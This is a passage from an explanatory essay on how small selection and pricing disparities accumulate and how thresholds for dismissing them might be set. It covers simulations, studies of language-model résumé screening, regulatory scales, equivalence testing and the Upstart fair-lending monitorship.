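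Du and colleagues added six forms of bias that other researchers had observed. Women gained slightly less from a success and lost slightly more from a failure, both alone and in teams with men. A few women lost standing for complaining about unfair treatment. Women also needed 20% more successes than men to qualify for "stretch" projects, which counted three times as much as ordinary ones. After 20 rounds of promotion with all six biases, men held 84% of the top jobs.

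The most frequent biases mattered most. Unequal access to stretch projects could transform a person's career but affected few people, while the small difference in credit applied to nearly every project.

In the 2021 version, each project leaves a woman about 0.3 points lower than a man with the same result. The outcome of a project moves her standing up or down by 10 points, so the bias is 0.03 standard deviations of one project's effect. If an employer selected people on a normally distributed score with a gap of that size, and set the cutoff so that 50% of men passed, about 49% of women would pass.

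Now suppose she completes *n* such projects. The bias always goes the same way, so it adds up to 0.3*n* points. Luck partly cancels out, and its typical size grows only with the square root, to about 10√*n*. The gap in standard deviations is therefore

0.3*n* ÷ 10√*n* = 0.03√*n*

After 100 projects the gap is 0.3 standard deviations, enough to turn 50% against 49% into 50% against 38%, and after 400 it is 0.6. These figures leave out promotions and the employees' random starting points. Tiny gaps become statistically significant in large samples for the same reason.

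In another version of the model, Du and colleagues let the bias at each level depend partly on the share of men at the level above and partly on attitudes in the wider society. If only the company's own make-up mattered, gender would explain 1% of the variation in project credit when the level above was 70% male, and 1.75% when it was 85% male. A widening gap would then increase the bias, which would widen the gap faster.

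One quota aimed for 70% women at every level above the lowest. After it ended, the disparity returned unless outside attitudes had no influence.

#### What the simulations assume

In *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) rebuilt the 1996 simulation to find out what its result depends on. The men's advantage takes decades of typical promotion cycles to develop. It also requires a constant difference between men's and women's average ratings, the same spread of ratings in both groups, and a low, steady rate of random departures.

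The design determines the timescale. With 1,425 employees and 15% leaving at random in each round, it takes about 45 rounds before only one of the original staff is likely to remain. If promotions are annual, that is 45 years, which is longer than most careers, and few companies keep the same structure and bias for that long.

Meldgin and colleagues found that the accumulated effect was larger when they assumed that fewer people left, presumably because fewer vacancies make promotion more selective, and smaller when they assumed that leaving depended more on performance. They also found that a difference in the spread of men's and women's ratings could matter more than a difference in their averages. They suggest that developing talent and recognising high performers might do more for women at the top than programmes to reduce bias in evaluations.

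In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) modeled companies of three sizes, the largest with about 27,500 managers on seven levels. Bias that explained 5% of the variation in ratings reduced women's share of the upper levels, but not as low as the 17% the researchers were trying to reproduce.

The result was much worse when the researchers also divided jobs between line positions, which run the business, and supporting staff positions. Only 5% of chief executives in the large company were then women, compared with 25% to 30% when the division was the only obstacle. Robison-Cox and colleagues also got a similar shortage of women at the top, with no bias in the ratings, by giving men's scores a 20% larger standard deviation. We therefore can't tell from a shortage of women in senior jobs what caused it.

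The assumption of constant bias may be the least realistic. Kordsmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Gender differences in performance and development potential and resulting impacts on promotions*, propose that bias in performance ratings depends on who rates whom and in what setting. If some managers favour men and others favour women, the biases will partly cancel over a career instead of adding up. But they also note research in which men still got more promotions when ratings hardly differed. A firm that audits only its ratings could miss a gap that arises later, when managers decide whom to promote.

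Du and colleagues claim only that biases of this kind can produce disparities as large as those in real companies, and they had no data for several of their settings, so their simulations don't show how fast real gaps grow. I find the square-root argument more persuasive than any simulated percentage of men at the top because it needs few assumptions. A small bias that repeats in the same direction, on decisions that feed into each other, will eventually become a large one. Before dismissing a one-point gap, an employer should therefore find out whether the decision is a single event or one of many that add up.

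### One model at many firms

A gap can also spread across employers when many of them use the same software. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that when one firm's model rejects someone for no good reason, this usually isn't a serious moral wrong, because the applicant can try elsewhere. But if every firm uses the same model, or models trained on the same data, the same person may be turned away everywhere. They suggest adding some randomness to decisions so that the same people don't always lose.

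A small disparity can shut many more people out of every job when employers use the same model. Suppose ten employers each pass 50% of men and 49% of women. If their decisions are independent, about 0.10% of men and 0.12% of women fail at all ten. Among 100,000 women, about 21 more fail at all ten than if women had passed at the men's rate. If all ten employers use one model that judges an applicant the same way every time, 50% of men and 51% of women fail at all ten, and the difference rises to 1,000 women.

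Whether the ten employers share a model or use separate ones, women pass the same number of tests on average, and an audit of any single employer would show the same one-point gap and the same adverse impact ratio. But sharing the model concentrates the losses on people who are then rejected by every employer. On Moreau's theory this is a difference in kind, because someone who can't get work at any of ten employers is much closer to losing a basic good than someone rejected by one.

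To test whether shared components cause this, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person?*, compared how often several systems all failed the same person with how often that would happen if the systems failed independently. Systems reliably failed the same people more often when they shared training data. The results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks. Using a common supplier therefore doesn't guarantee identical rejections, and the example of ten employers using a single model is the extreme case.

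#### Small gaps in language models

Employers have begun to use large language models to screen applications, so small gaps in the models' scores could affect many applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names that suggested different races and genders. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave Black men lower ones. At a typical cut-off, the differences would change the probability of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

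Most courts and agencies would hardly notice gaps of that size at a single employer. But if a million Black men applied through systems with a two-point gap, about 20,000 more of them would be rejected than without the gap. The direction of the bias also matters, because comparing all men with all women would hide the disadvantage specific to Black men. The models in the study date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the figures show what a small gap in such a system can look like but may not describe the tools employers use now.

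The size of a gap can also depend on whether an employer asks a model to choose between candidates or rate them separately. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of equally qualified candidates, one with a male name and one with a female name. The models picked the woman about 57% of the time. When they rated each résumé separately, they scored women higher by a negligible amount.

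A slight preference can decide between two candidates who are otherwise tied, as Rozado's were by design. The effect should be smaller among real applicants, who differ more. But if an employer uses the model to choose between finalists, an audit of the model's ratings would not measure the disparity in those choices.

Employers often answer such concerns by saying that a person makes the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this safeguard with 528 people who screened résumés alongside a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI advice or when the advice favoured no race. When the system favoured one group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases.

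Some of the simulated preferences were strong, so the experiment can't show how faithfully people would pass on a two-point gap. But a reviewer would find a gap that small even harder to notice, because it would change only one outcome in 50 applications on average.

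## How could a threshold be set?

Anyone who wants to dismiss small disparities must choose a threshold and justify it. The threshold can be based on official convention, the precision of the data, the number of people affected or the consequences of wrong decisions. Statisticians can also use equivalence testing to show that a gap is smaller than a chosen limit. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same gap. Suppose a lender's model approves 50% of men and 49.5% of women, a difference of half a percentage point and an adverse impact ratio of 0.99.

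### An official scale

The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, or OFCCP, is a Labor Department agency that for decades checked federal contractors for discrimination. In 2020 it published two scales for judging whether a disparity was practically significant, one for selection rates and one for average pay:

| Practically significant? | Adverse impact ratio | Pay gap |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Above 0.9 | Below 1% |
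| Unlikely | 0.8 to 0.9 | 1% to 2% |
| Likely | 0.7 to 0.8 | 2% to 5% |
| Very likely | Below 0.7 | Above 5% |

An employer needs only its selection rates to use the first scale. On that scale, a ratio of 0.99 like the lender's is very unlikely to matter, but so is the ratio of 0.94 in the 1978 agencies' arrest-record example. The agencies treated that disparity as adverse impact because the policy rejected Hispanic applicants two and a half times as often. The scale compares only success rates, so it misses large differences in failure rates when most people pass.

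The two scales are also hard to reconcile. If women earn 4% less than men, the gap is likely to be practically significant, but if their selection rate is 4% lower, it is very unlikely to be. One possible defence is that a pay gap costs women money every month, whereas a small selection gap changes the result for only a few applicants, though those few lose the whole job.

OFCCP's 2019 guidance, which the law firm Littler quotes, described practical significance as a question of "meaningful harm to the disfavored group" and acknowledged that no measure of it was universally accepted. The agency did not offer the scales as a definition, and it also considered other measures, such as the number of people affected. Its 2020 explanation was not legally binding.

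Under a binding rule of November 2020, OFCCP generally had to show that a disparity was both statistically and practically significant before it could send a contractor a formal notice of potential discrimination. This applied even to intentional discrimination, although strong documents or testimony could be enough without statistical evidence. The Supreme Court's later decision in *Muldrow* requires only "some harm" from intentional discrimination, which is hard to reconcile with requiring a disparity to be of a certain size.

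The agency dropped the requirement three years later. OFCCP's *Pre-enforcement Notice and Conciliation Procedures* (2023) explained that practical significance does not appear in Title VII and that several appeals courts do not require it. The agency also reported that the 2020 rule, which was meant to give contractors more certainty, had led to time-consuming disputes about how to apply it. A new administration had taken over by then, so this assessment was not neutral, but it suggests that a published scale may not settle disputes.

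The agency has since lost most of the authority behind the scale, which is now only a historical example of how a regulator chose its numbers. President Trump revoked the 1965 order on discrimination by federal contractors in January 2025, and OFCCP's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026) removed the regulations under that order, effective 26 October 2026. The rule also removed the Labor Department's copy of the Uniform Guidelines, but not other agencies' copies.

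### The psychologists' effect sizes

Industrial psychologists have instead proposed basing the threshold on measures of effect size used in research. In *Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact* (2012), Murphy and Jacobs recommend two measures, the standardised mean difference and the percentage of variance that group membership explains. If either is small, they would not treat the difference as evidence of adverse impact, even if it is statistically significant. They argue that this would spare employers and courts frivolous claims and let enforcement agencies concentrate on serious discrimination.

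But the percentage of variance explained can make a large gap look trivial, as it did in the simulated careers. If an employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women from groups of equal size, sex explains only about 1% of the variation in who gets selected, although the adverse impact ratio is 0.8, which is at the four-fifths threshold.

Cohen's *h*, another measure that OFCCP listed in its guidance, applies directly to selection rates:

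*h* = 2 arcsin √*a* − 2 arcsin √*b*

If an employer selects 50% of men, an *h* of 0.2, which Cohen again called small, means that it selects 40% of women, so the convention matches the four-fifths rule at that rate. But if the employer selects only 2% of men, the same *h* means that it selects about 0.2% of women, less than a tenth of the men's rate. Mitratech, a company that sells compliance software, mentions 0.8 as the level at which *h* becomes large. If the employer selects 50% of men, an *h* of 0.8 means that it selects only 14% of women.

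Cohen's labels describe typical effect sizes in psychological research, and he had no reason to consider what a court should excuse. Oswald, Dunleavy and Shaw survey the measures in a 2017 handbook chapter, *Measuring Practical Significance in Adverse Impact Analysis*. Using a single measure makes decisions more consistent but can miss some disparities, while allowing several lets each side pick the one that suits it.

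### The smallest gap the data can detect

A firm might set its threshold at the smallest gap it can distinguish from chance, since it can't respond sensibly to a smaller one. To calculate that gap, it needs only the size of each group and a rough estimate of the selection rates. For two groups of *n* people each, with rates near 50%, the smallest statistically significant gap is 1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ *n*).

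A true gap of that size would be significant only about half the time, because chance makes the measured gap larger in some samples and smaller in others. A true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors for a test to detect it four times out of five.

| People per group | Smallest significant gap | Gap detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
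| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.14 points | 0.20 points |

With the same model and approval rates, the lender's half-point gap falls below this threshold for 10,000 men and 10,000 women, and above it for a million of each. It becomes significant at about 77,000 per group.

The threshold also depends on how evenly applicants are split between the groups. Mitratech reports that a gap of 7.9 points is statistically significant in a pool of 1,000 applicants. That figure fits a pool with 200 people in one group and 800 in the other, when about half of them succeed. With 500 in each group, a gap of 6.3 points would be significant. (Mitratech's figure for 5,000 applicants is 2.1 points, but the same calculation with a 20/80 split gives 3.5.) Under this method, an employer with few Black applicants would be allowed a larger gap than one with many.

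An employer could also raise its own threshold by splitting its records into smaller audits. If 12,000 men and 12,000 women apply each year, the smallest statistically significant gap is about 1.3 percentage points in an annual audit and 4.4 in a monthly one.

The precision of the data still helps decide whether a threshold is practical. A rule that requires employers to act on one-point gaps is of little use to a firm with 100 applicants, because it can't measure a gap that small. But a gap the firm can't measure may still do harm, which is a reason to collect more data.

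### The number of people affected

The most direct way to measure the harm is to count the people who lose out. This count, called the shortfall, is the gap multiplied by the number of applicants in the disadvantaged group. The lender's half-point gap means 5,000 lost approvals if a million women apply, but only one if 200 apply.

A threshold based on the shortfall is stricter for large firms. If the threshold is ten lost approvals, a lender with 200 women applicants could have a gap of five percentage points, while one with a million could have a gap of only a thousandth of a point. Unlike the threshold based on precision, this one has a moral rationale, because the same gap means that a larger lender turns away more women.

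But the shortfall also depends on whose applicants are counted. Suppose a vendor supplies the same model to 5,000 lenders, each with 200 women applicants. If each lender has a shortfall of one approval, the total across the vendor's customers is 5,000. If the threshold applies to each lender separately, nobody has to act, even though a single change by the vendor could help all those women.

A count also leaves out how much each person loses. A federal proposal on age discrimination, described by Local Job Network, would have made both the degree of injury and the number of people harmed relevant. Including both makes sense because 100 lost jobs are much worse than 100 missed discount offers, but someone must then judge how severe each kind of harm is.

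Courts are not always persuaded by a shortfall that is large in standard deviations. In *Apsley v. Boeing* (2012), older workers sued after Boeing sold several plants and the new owner rehired only some of the staff. According to DCI Consulting's *Practical Significance Needed for Large Sample Comparisons*, one of the workers' experts calculated that 8,028 older workers should have been recommended for rehiring. The actual number was 7,968, which is 60 people, or more than five standard deviations, below the expected number.

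The Tenth Circuit accepted that the difference was statistically significant but not that it was practically significant, since the older workers had received over 99% of the recommendations the expert predicted. The decision is hard to reconcile with Ko's count, which puts the Tenth Circuit among the courts that oppose a size requirement. It also shows that a disparity's apparent size depends on how it is described, because 60 people sounds like far more than a shortfall of less than 1%.

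#### Would a few different decisions remove the finding?

The agencies that issued the 1978 Uniform Guidelines were reluctant to act on a gap that one different hire would reverse. Courts have extended this idea by asking how many more members of the disadvantaged group the employer would have had to select to make the gap statistically insignificant. Mitratech cites *Waisome* and *United States v. Virginia* as cases where that number was small and this counted against the plaintiffs.

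This mostly measures how strong the evidence is, even though it is expressed as a number of people. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. Most people would consider that 15-point gap large, but it would stop being statistically significant if two more women were selected. The lender's half-point gap is much smaller, but with a million men and a million women, about 3,600 more women would have to be approved before it stopped being significant.

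A court applying the test would therefore dismiss a claim based on the 15-point gap and allow one based on the half-point gap. It would probably also have allowed the claim in *Apsley*. If the shortfall of 60 people was five standard deviations, each standard deviation was 12 people, so about 36 recommendations would have had to go to older workers instead of younger ones to reduce the shortfall to two standard deviations. The test is a reasonable check on a finding from a small sample, but courts shouldn't use it to decide whether a disparity is trivial.

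### The costs of error

A threshold can also reflect the harm that mistakes cause. Fair employers will have to defend themselves against chance results if it is too strict, and real disparities will go unexamined if it is too lenient.

In *An analysis of the properties of a potential replacement of the four-fifths rule*, Jaikes and Rodriguez consider raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. They are concerned that employers planning layoffs hire consultants to adjust the list of names until the results pass the usual tests. A stricter threshold would leave less room for this. They simulated pools of 10 to 60 people 10,000 times, both with no true disparity and with a true ratio of 0.5. Raising the threshold increased false alarms and reduced missed cases.

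The table below illustrates the same trade-off with a simple calculation. A false alarm occurs when both groups have a true selection rate of 50% but the ratio of women's selection rate to men's falls below the threshold by chance. A missed case occurs when the true rates are 50% for men and 35% for women but the ratio stays at or above the threshold.

| People per group | False alarms, line at 0.8 | False alarms, line at 0.9 | Missed cases, line at 0.8 | Missed cases, line at 0.9 |
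|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 23% | 35% | 37% | 25% |
| 100 | 6% | 23% | 22% | 7% |
| 1,000 | Under 0.1% | 1% | 0.6% | Under 0.1% |

With 100 people per group, raising the line increases the false alarm rate by about 17 percentage points and reduces the rate of missed cases by about 15. If half of all selection procedures have a disparity like this, raising the line is worthwhile as long as a missed case is slightly worse than a false alarm. If only one procedure in ten has one, a missed case must be about ten times as bad.

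Nobody knows these proportions, and employers and rejected applicants will disagree about how much harm errors do. The harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only leads an agency to ask for more information, a false one does little harm and a strict threshold makes sense. If it leads directly to liability, the case for a stricter threshold is much weaker.

With 1,000 people per group, both kinds of error are rare, so reducing them is no longer a strong reason to choose either threshold. The choice matters mainly when the true ratio falls between the two, as 0.85 does. Failing to flag that disparity is an error only if it is large enough to matter, and the purpose of the threshold was to define how large that is. Considering how much harm each kind of error does can improve a threshold only after someone has decided which disparities are worth finding.

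### Requiring both size and significance

A court could require a disparity to pass both a significance test and a size test, because the two fail in different ways. In *What Happened in Hazelwood* (1984), Meier, Sacks and Zabell defend requiring a ratio below 0.8 before finding a disparate impact. Gastwirth, Miao and Pan also discuss how the two kinds of significance relate in *On the interplay between practical and statistical significance in equal employment cases* (2022). OFCCP combined the tests in its enforcement policy, saying that a ratio below 0.8 was only an initial indicator and that it generally would not pursue one unless the disparity was also statistically and practically significant.

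When a gap must pass both a significance test and a size test, usually only one of the tests affects the result. If an employer selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8 and the gap is 10 percentage points, which becomes significant at just under 200 people per group. With fewer people, a gap has to be larger than 10 points to be significant, so the size test adds nothing. The significance test adds nothing in larger samples, such as a lender's million applicants, because any gap of 10 points or more is significant.

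Courts also tend to apply the size test as if the measured ratio were exact. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the employer selects 50% of the men and 40% of the women. The ratio is 0.8, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.73 to 0.88. If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, about half of all samples will fall below 0.8, however large the samples are, so two employers with identical procedures could easily get opposite results.

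### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no gap. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and the decision-maker must produce data that contradict that assumption. Drug regulators use the same reasoning for generic medicines. A manufacturer must show that the body absorbs the copy about as well as the original, usually between 80% and 125% as much.

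A lender could carry out the test in these steps:

1. Choose the largest gap that it would consider trivial. This is the margin, and the lender must choose it before looking at the results.
2. Measure the gap and its standard error.
3. Calculate the 90% confidence interval, which is the measured gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors.
4. Conclude that the gap is trivial only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions.

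The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for a gap that disadvantages women and one for a gap that disadvantages men. Each has a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the gap is within the margin.

Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply to the lender, and the measured gap is 0.5 points. The standard error is √(0.5 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.71 points. The interval is 0.5 ± 1.16, or about −0.7 to 1.7 points. The lender has shown that the gap is smaller than two points, but not that it is smaller than one.

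A significance test on the same data would find no significant difference, since the gap is only 0.7 standard errors. The two tests can give any combination of answers:

| People per group | 90% interval for a measured gap of 0.5 points | Statistically significant? | Shown to be under 2 points? | Shown to be under 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −11.1 to 12.1 | No | No | No |
| 10,000 | −0.7 to 1.7 | No | Yes | No |
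| 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With 100,000 people per group, the lender has strong evidence that the gap is both real and small. Critics of significance tests worry about this situation, and equivalence testing handles it well. A large firm is no longer at a disadvantage for having more data, because the extra data makes it easier to show that a small gap is small. Equivalence testing also removes the incentive to audit in small batches.

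The test's main drawback is the burden it puts on small employers. If an employer has 100 men and 100 women and selects the same share of each, the interval around the measured gap still extends about 11.6 points on either side. To show that the gap is under two points, the employer would need about 3,400 people per group with identical measured rates. It would be unfair to treat an employer as having discriminated because it has too few people to pass the test. A law could instead use the test only to grant an exemption, so that an employer that can't pass it is in the same legal position as before.

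Switzerland's pay test puts the burden the other way round, so uncertainty in the data favors the firm. A firm fails only if its unexplained pay gap is statistically significantly greater than 5%. Suppose a firm has an estimated gap of 4% with a standard error of two percentage points. It passes the Swiss test, but it would fail an equivalence test with a 5% margin because its confidence interval extends to 7.3%.

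An equivalence test can also show whether an alternative model's performance stays within a tolerance. If two models are each correct 80% of the time on separate samples of 10,000 cases, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy extends about 0.9 points on either side of zero. A firm could therefore show that switching models reduces accuracy by less than one point. It could never prove statistically that it met a legal standard allowing no loss at all, because even a huge sample leaves some uncertainty.

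The test doesn't determine what the margin should be. A lender that sets it at ten percentage points could use data from a few hundred applicants to classify a serious disparity as "trivial". Whoever sets the margin has to justify it by what people stand to lose, and that should probably be someone other than the lender.

### Fixed numbers and case-by-case judgment

A margin can be absolute, such as two percentage points, or relative, such as a ratio of 0.9. An absolute margin is too lenient when selection rates are low. Under a two-point margin, an employer that hires 3% of men could hire just over 1% of women. Ratios are too lenient when selection rates are high. Under a ratio of 0.9, a landlord that accepts 90% of white applicants could reject Black applicants almost twice as often as white applicants (19% versus 10%).

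One solution is to dismiss a gap only if it is small by every measure, so that defendants can't choose the most flattering one. For example, a regulator could require a difference under two percentage points, an adverse impact ratio above 0.9 and a ratio of rejection rates below 1.1. The lender's rates of 50% and 49.5% would meet all three conditions. Pass rates of 98% and 96% would not, because women fail twice as often. Hiring rates of 2% and 1.5% would not either, because their adverse impact ratio is 0.75.

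It would also require a justification for some very small differences, such as the 0.2-point gap in Justice Alito's photo identification example, where Black voters are three times as likely as white voters to lack identification.

A fixed number is predictable and easy to apply, but firms may aim for the edge of the permitted range, and the same number rarely suits both a mortgage and a discount offer. Case-by-case judgment can take account of what is at stake, how long a gap has lasted and whether it adds to other gaps. But employers can't predict the result, as nine years of litigation in *Seymour-Smith* showed. OFCCP tried to combine the two approaches, using published bands and a "holistic evaluation", and still ended up in disputes with contractors.

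A better compromise would be to fix the procedure and let the margin vary. A regulator could specify which measures to use, how long a period the data must cover and how confident a firm must be that the gap is below the margin. It could then set a narrow margin for jobs and housing, and a wider one for decisions with minor consequences. Firms would know the rules in advance and have less opportunity to choose a measure or sample after seeing the results.

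The margin would still need to suit its purpose. When a firm compares two models, the effort of searching further may justify stopping, but that effort does not affect whether the original disparity needs a justification.

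## What happened when lenders and insurers applied thresholds to real models?

Upstart, an American company whose software approves and prices personal loans for banks, let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax test its model for disparities between 2020 and 2024. The firm worked with data scientists and a statistician. They had to decide how large a disparity must be before the lender looks for an alternative model, how much the alternative must reduce the disparity, and how much accuracy the lender must give up. Upstart agreed with them about when to start looking, but not about how much accuracy to give up.

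In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that lenders like Upstart charged people more for having attended historically Black or mainly Hispanic colleges. Upstart disputed this, but that December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. Relman Colfax describes this dispute over education data in its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

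By then Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by entrance exam scores. It grouped them by graduates' income instead, and adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges matched the others on average. The monitor tested only the revised model, so its results don't show how the earlier model treated these borrowers.

### The cut-offs for approvals and prices

Upstart's model predicts whether an applicant will default or repay early. A pricing program turns those predictions into an interest rate, and Upstart rejects the applicant if the rate is above every eligible bank's maximum. The monitor could therefore measure disparities in both approvals and prices. Lenders rarely know an applicant's race, so the monitor used estimates of race based on surnames and addresses.

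In the second report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021), the monitor required a disparity to pass a statistical and a practical test before it would look for an alternative:

| Outcome | Statistically significant | Practically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | More than two standard deviations | Adverse impact ratio below 0.90 |
| Interest rate | p-value of 0.05 or less | Standardised mean difference above 0.30 |

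In the monitor's experience, many financial institutions use the same practical cut-offs internally. The monitor preferred a threshold of 0.90 to the four-fifths rule because a lender can adjust an automated model and predict the results fairly precisely, which is much harder with a hiring test. The monitor also did not adjust for differences in creditworthiness. A credit score may be a legitimate reason to reject someone, but adjusting for it would hide the possibility that another score predicts default equally well with a smaller disparity.

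The cut-off for prices is much more lenient than the one for approvals. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the adverse impact ratio is 0.90. With normally distributed scores, a gap of about 0.13 standard deviations, less than half the cut-off for prices, would produce those rates.

In the first quarter of 2021, Black and female applicants had lower approval rates than their comparison groups, but only Black applicants' rate was below 90% of their comparison group's. Black, Hispanic and female applicants also faced higher interest rates on average. None of the interest rate gaps exceeded 0.30 standard deviations, so the monitor didn't pursue them.

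A price gap below the cut-off can still cost borrowers a lot. If interest rates have a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, a gap of 0.29 standard deviations is about 2 points, or nearly $200 in the first year on a $10,000 loan.

Approval gaps and price gaps also depend on each other. A bank with a low maximum rate rejects people whom another bank would accept at a high rate, so the same risk scores can produce a larger approval gap at the first bank and a larger price gap at the second. The monitor used a bank with the highest maximum rate on the platform, and banks with lower maximums may well have had larger approval gaps.

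#### Rules for choosing an alternative

The approval gap for Black applicants led to a search for a less discriminatory model. Under the monitor's rules, an alternative could qualify only if it met these conditions:

- Its performance was not meaningfully worse than the baseline model's.
- It passed the lender's ordinary checks on model quality, such as performing consistently on different samples.
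- It did not create a new disparity for another group that was both statistically and practically significant.
- It did not worsen another group's existing practically significant disparity by a statistically significant amount, however small.
- It did not introduce a meaningful new bias against another group, for example by predicting its members' risk much less accurately.

If several models qualified, the monitor might choose the one with the largest improvement, or the one that most reduced the total shortfall in approvals across the disadvantaged groups.

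A practical cut-off can help a disadvantaged group when an alternative model affects several groups differently. The monitor imagined a model that raises the adverse impact ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. If every significant decline counted, the small decline for women would block the large improvement for Black applicants. With a cut-off of 0.90, the lender can adopt the model because the ratio for women stays above it.

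But the cut-off also makes the result depend on a group's starting ratio. An alternative that lowers the ratio for Hispanic applicants from 0.91 to 0.89 fails, while one that lowers it from 0.99 to 0.91 can pass, although the decline is four times as large.

The monitor set no minimum size for the improvement itself. It explained in the third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), that an improvement had to be statistically significant but did not have to be practically significant. The monitor knew of no court or agency that had rejected an alternative because the improvement was too small.

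### The alternative the monitor would have recommended

In Upstart's figures for the first quarter of 2022, Black and female applicants again had lower approval rates than their comparison groups. Hispanic applicants, who had compared favourably a year earlier, now had a lower rate too. Only Black applicants had an approval-rate ratio below 0.90. The public reports omit the exact ratios to protect Upstart's commercial information.

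The monitor searched for alternative models by removing different combinations of variables and adjusting the settings that control how the model learns. It decided how much additional prediction error was acceptable based on the uncertainty in the baseline model's performance.

Upstart measures error by dividing its loan records into equal parts, training the model on all but one and testing it on the part left out. It does this once for each part and averages the results. With five parts, the average had a standard error of 10 points on Upstart's confidential error scale, so a repeat of the test on similar data had about a 68% chance of producing an average within 10 points of the original. The monitor therefore accepted any alternative model whose average error was no more than 10 points higher.

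It considered two candidates in detail, which it called Model 2 and Model 4:

| Change from the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Adverse impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | Better still, with every group at 0.90 or above |
| Loans accepted by applicants | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
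| Expected annual return | 0.45 points lower | 1.27 points lower |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. It predicted default as well as the baseline, and most of the concern about harming borrowers with loans they can't repay depends on that prediction. Model 4 caught fewer of the people who went on to default, but it also wrongly labelled fewer reliable borrowers as likely defaulters. The monitor didn't recommend Model 4 because its error was outside the 10-point range.

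The profit estimates are the strongest evidence against Model 2, since few investors would dismiss a 3.6% loss as trivial. But the calculation assumes that the baseline model's predictions are correct. If the baseline wrongly rates a borrower as a bad risk, the calculation shows a loss on that person's loan even if the person repays. The monitor found that the baseline predicted too many defaults, so the real loss may have been smaller. Upstart would have earned more from either alternative, because it collects a fee on each loan, while its banks and investors would have borne the direct losses.

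Upstart never had to decide whether to adopt Model 2, because it updated its own model before the analysis was finished. The monitor instead recommended that Upstart apply the same method to later versions.

### The impasse over accuracy

By the final report in 2024, Upstart had adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 cut-off for starting a search. It also said it had developed a more effective search method, in which a second model checks the first for disparities and helps to reduce them. But because of the operating costs, it planned to use this method only when the ratio fell below 0.80. Between 0.80 and 0.90, it would usually rely on the older method.

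Upstart refused to adopt the 10-point range or any similar allowance based on the baseline's uncertainty. It argued that its business depends on the most accurate predictions possible, because the banks and investors who supply the money are highly sensitive to errors. Upstart said it could not accept a loss of accuracy that a traditional bank might tolerate.

It also objected to the statistics. The monitor asked whether the alternative's average error fell within the baseline's likely range. Upstart compared the two models directly on the same parts of the data and measured the uncertainty in the difference. A simplified example shows why the answers can conflict. Suppose five tests give these errors, where lower is better:

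| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative | 484 | 496 | 505 | 515 | 525 | 505 |
| Difference | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The baseline's average has a standard error of about 7 points. The monitor would accept an average error of up to 507, so the alternative qualifies. But the alternative is worse in every test, and the standard error of the difference is only about 0.3 points, so Upstart would conclude with great confidence that the alternative is less accurate.

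Upstart's method is better for identifying the more accurate model. Some parts of the data are harder to predict than others, and comparing both models on the same parts removes most of that variation. The monitor replied, correctly, that a difference can be statistically certain and still too small to affect the business. But the baseline's standard error is a poor measure of business impact because it shrinks as the amount of testing grows. With 15 tests instead of 5, the monitor calculated a range of about 5 points instead of 10. Model 2 would have qualified either way, but only narrowly.

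The monitor argued that Upstart had already accepted the risk of performance anywhere in the baseline's range by deploying the model. This argument isn't very convincing, because someone who accepts an investment that might return 2% more or less than expected hasn't agreed to swap it for one whose expected return is 2% lower.

The monitor made a more persuasive argument by testing models on later loans. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the baseline's on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of the five parts of the data. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the economy and the applicants changed, so it is a weak reason to keep the larger disparity.

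However, the test used a simpler model than Upstart's. The monitor had also chosen which variables to remove using data that included the later loans, which could have made the alternative look better than it was.

#### What a court might decide

The monitor thought a court was likely to accept its approach. The test in the official commentary on federal lending rules was whether a lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by a less discriminatory method. Some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective", but one trial court said this meant comparable, not identical. In employment cases, courts have let cities treat similar test scores as tied, since small differences may reflect only measurement error.

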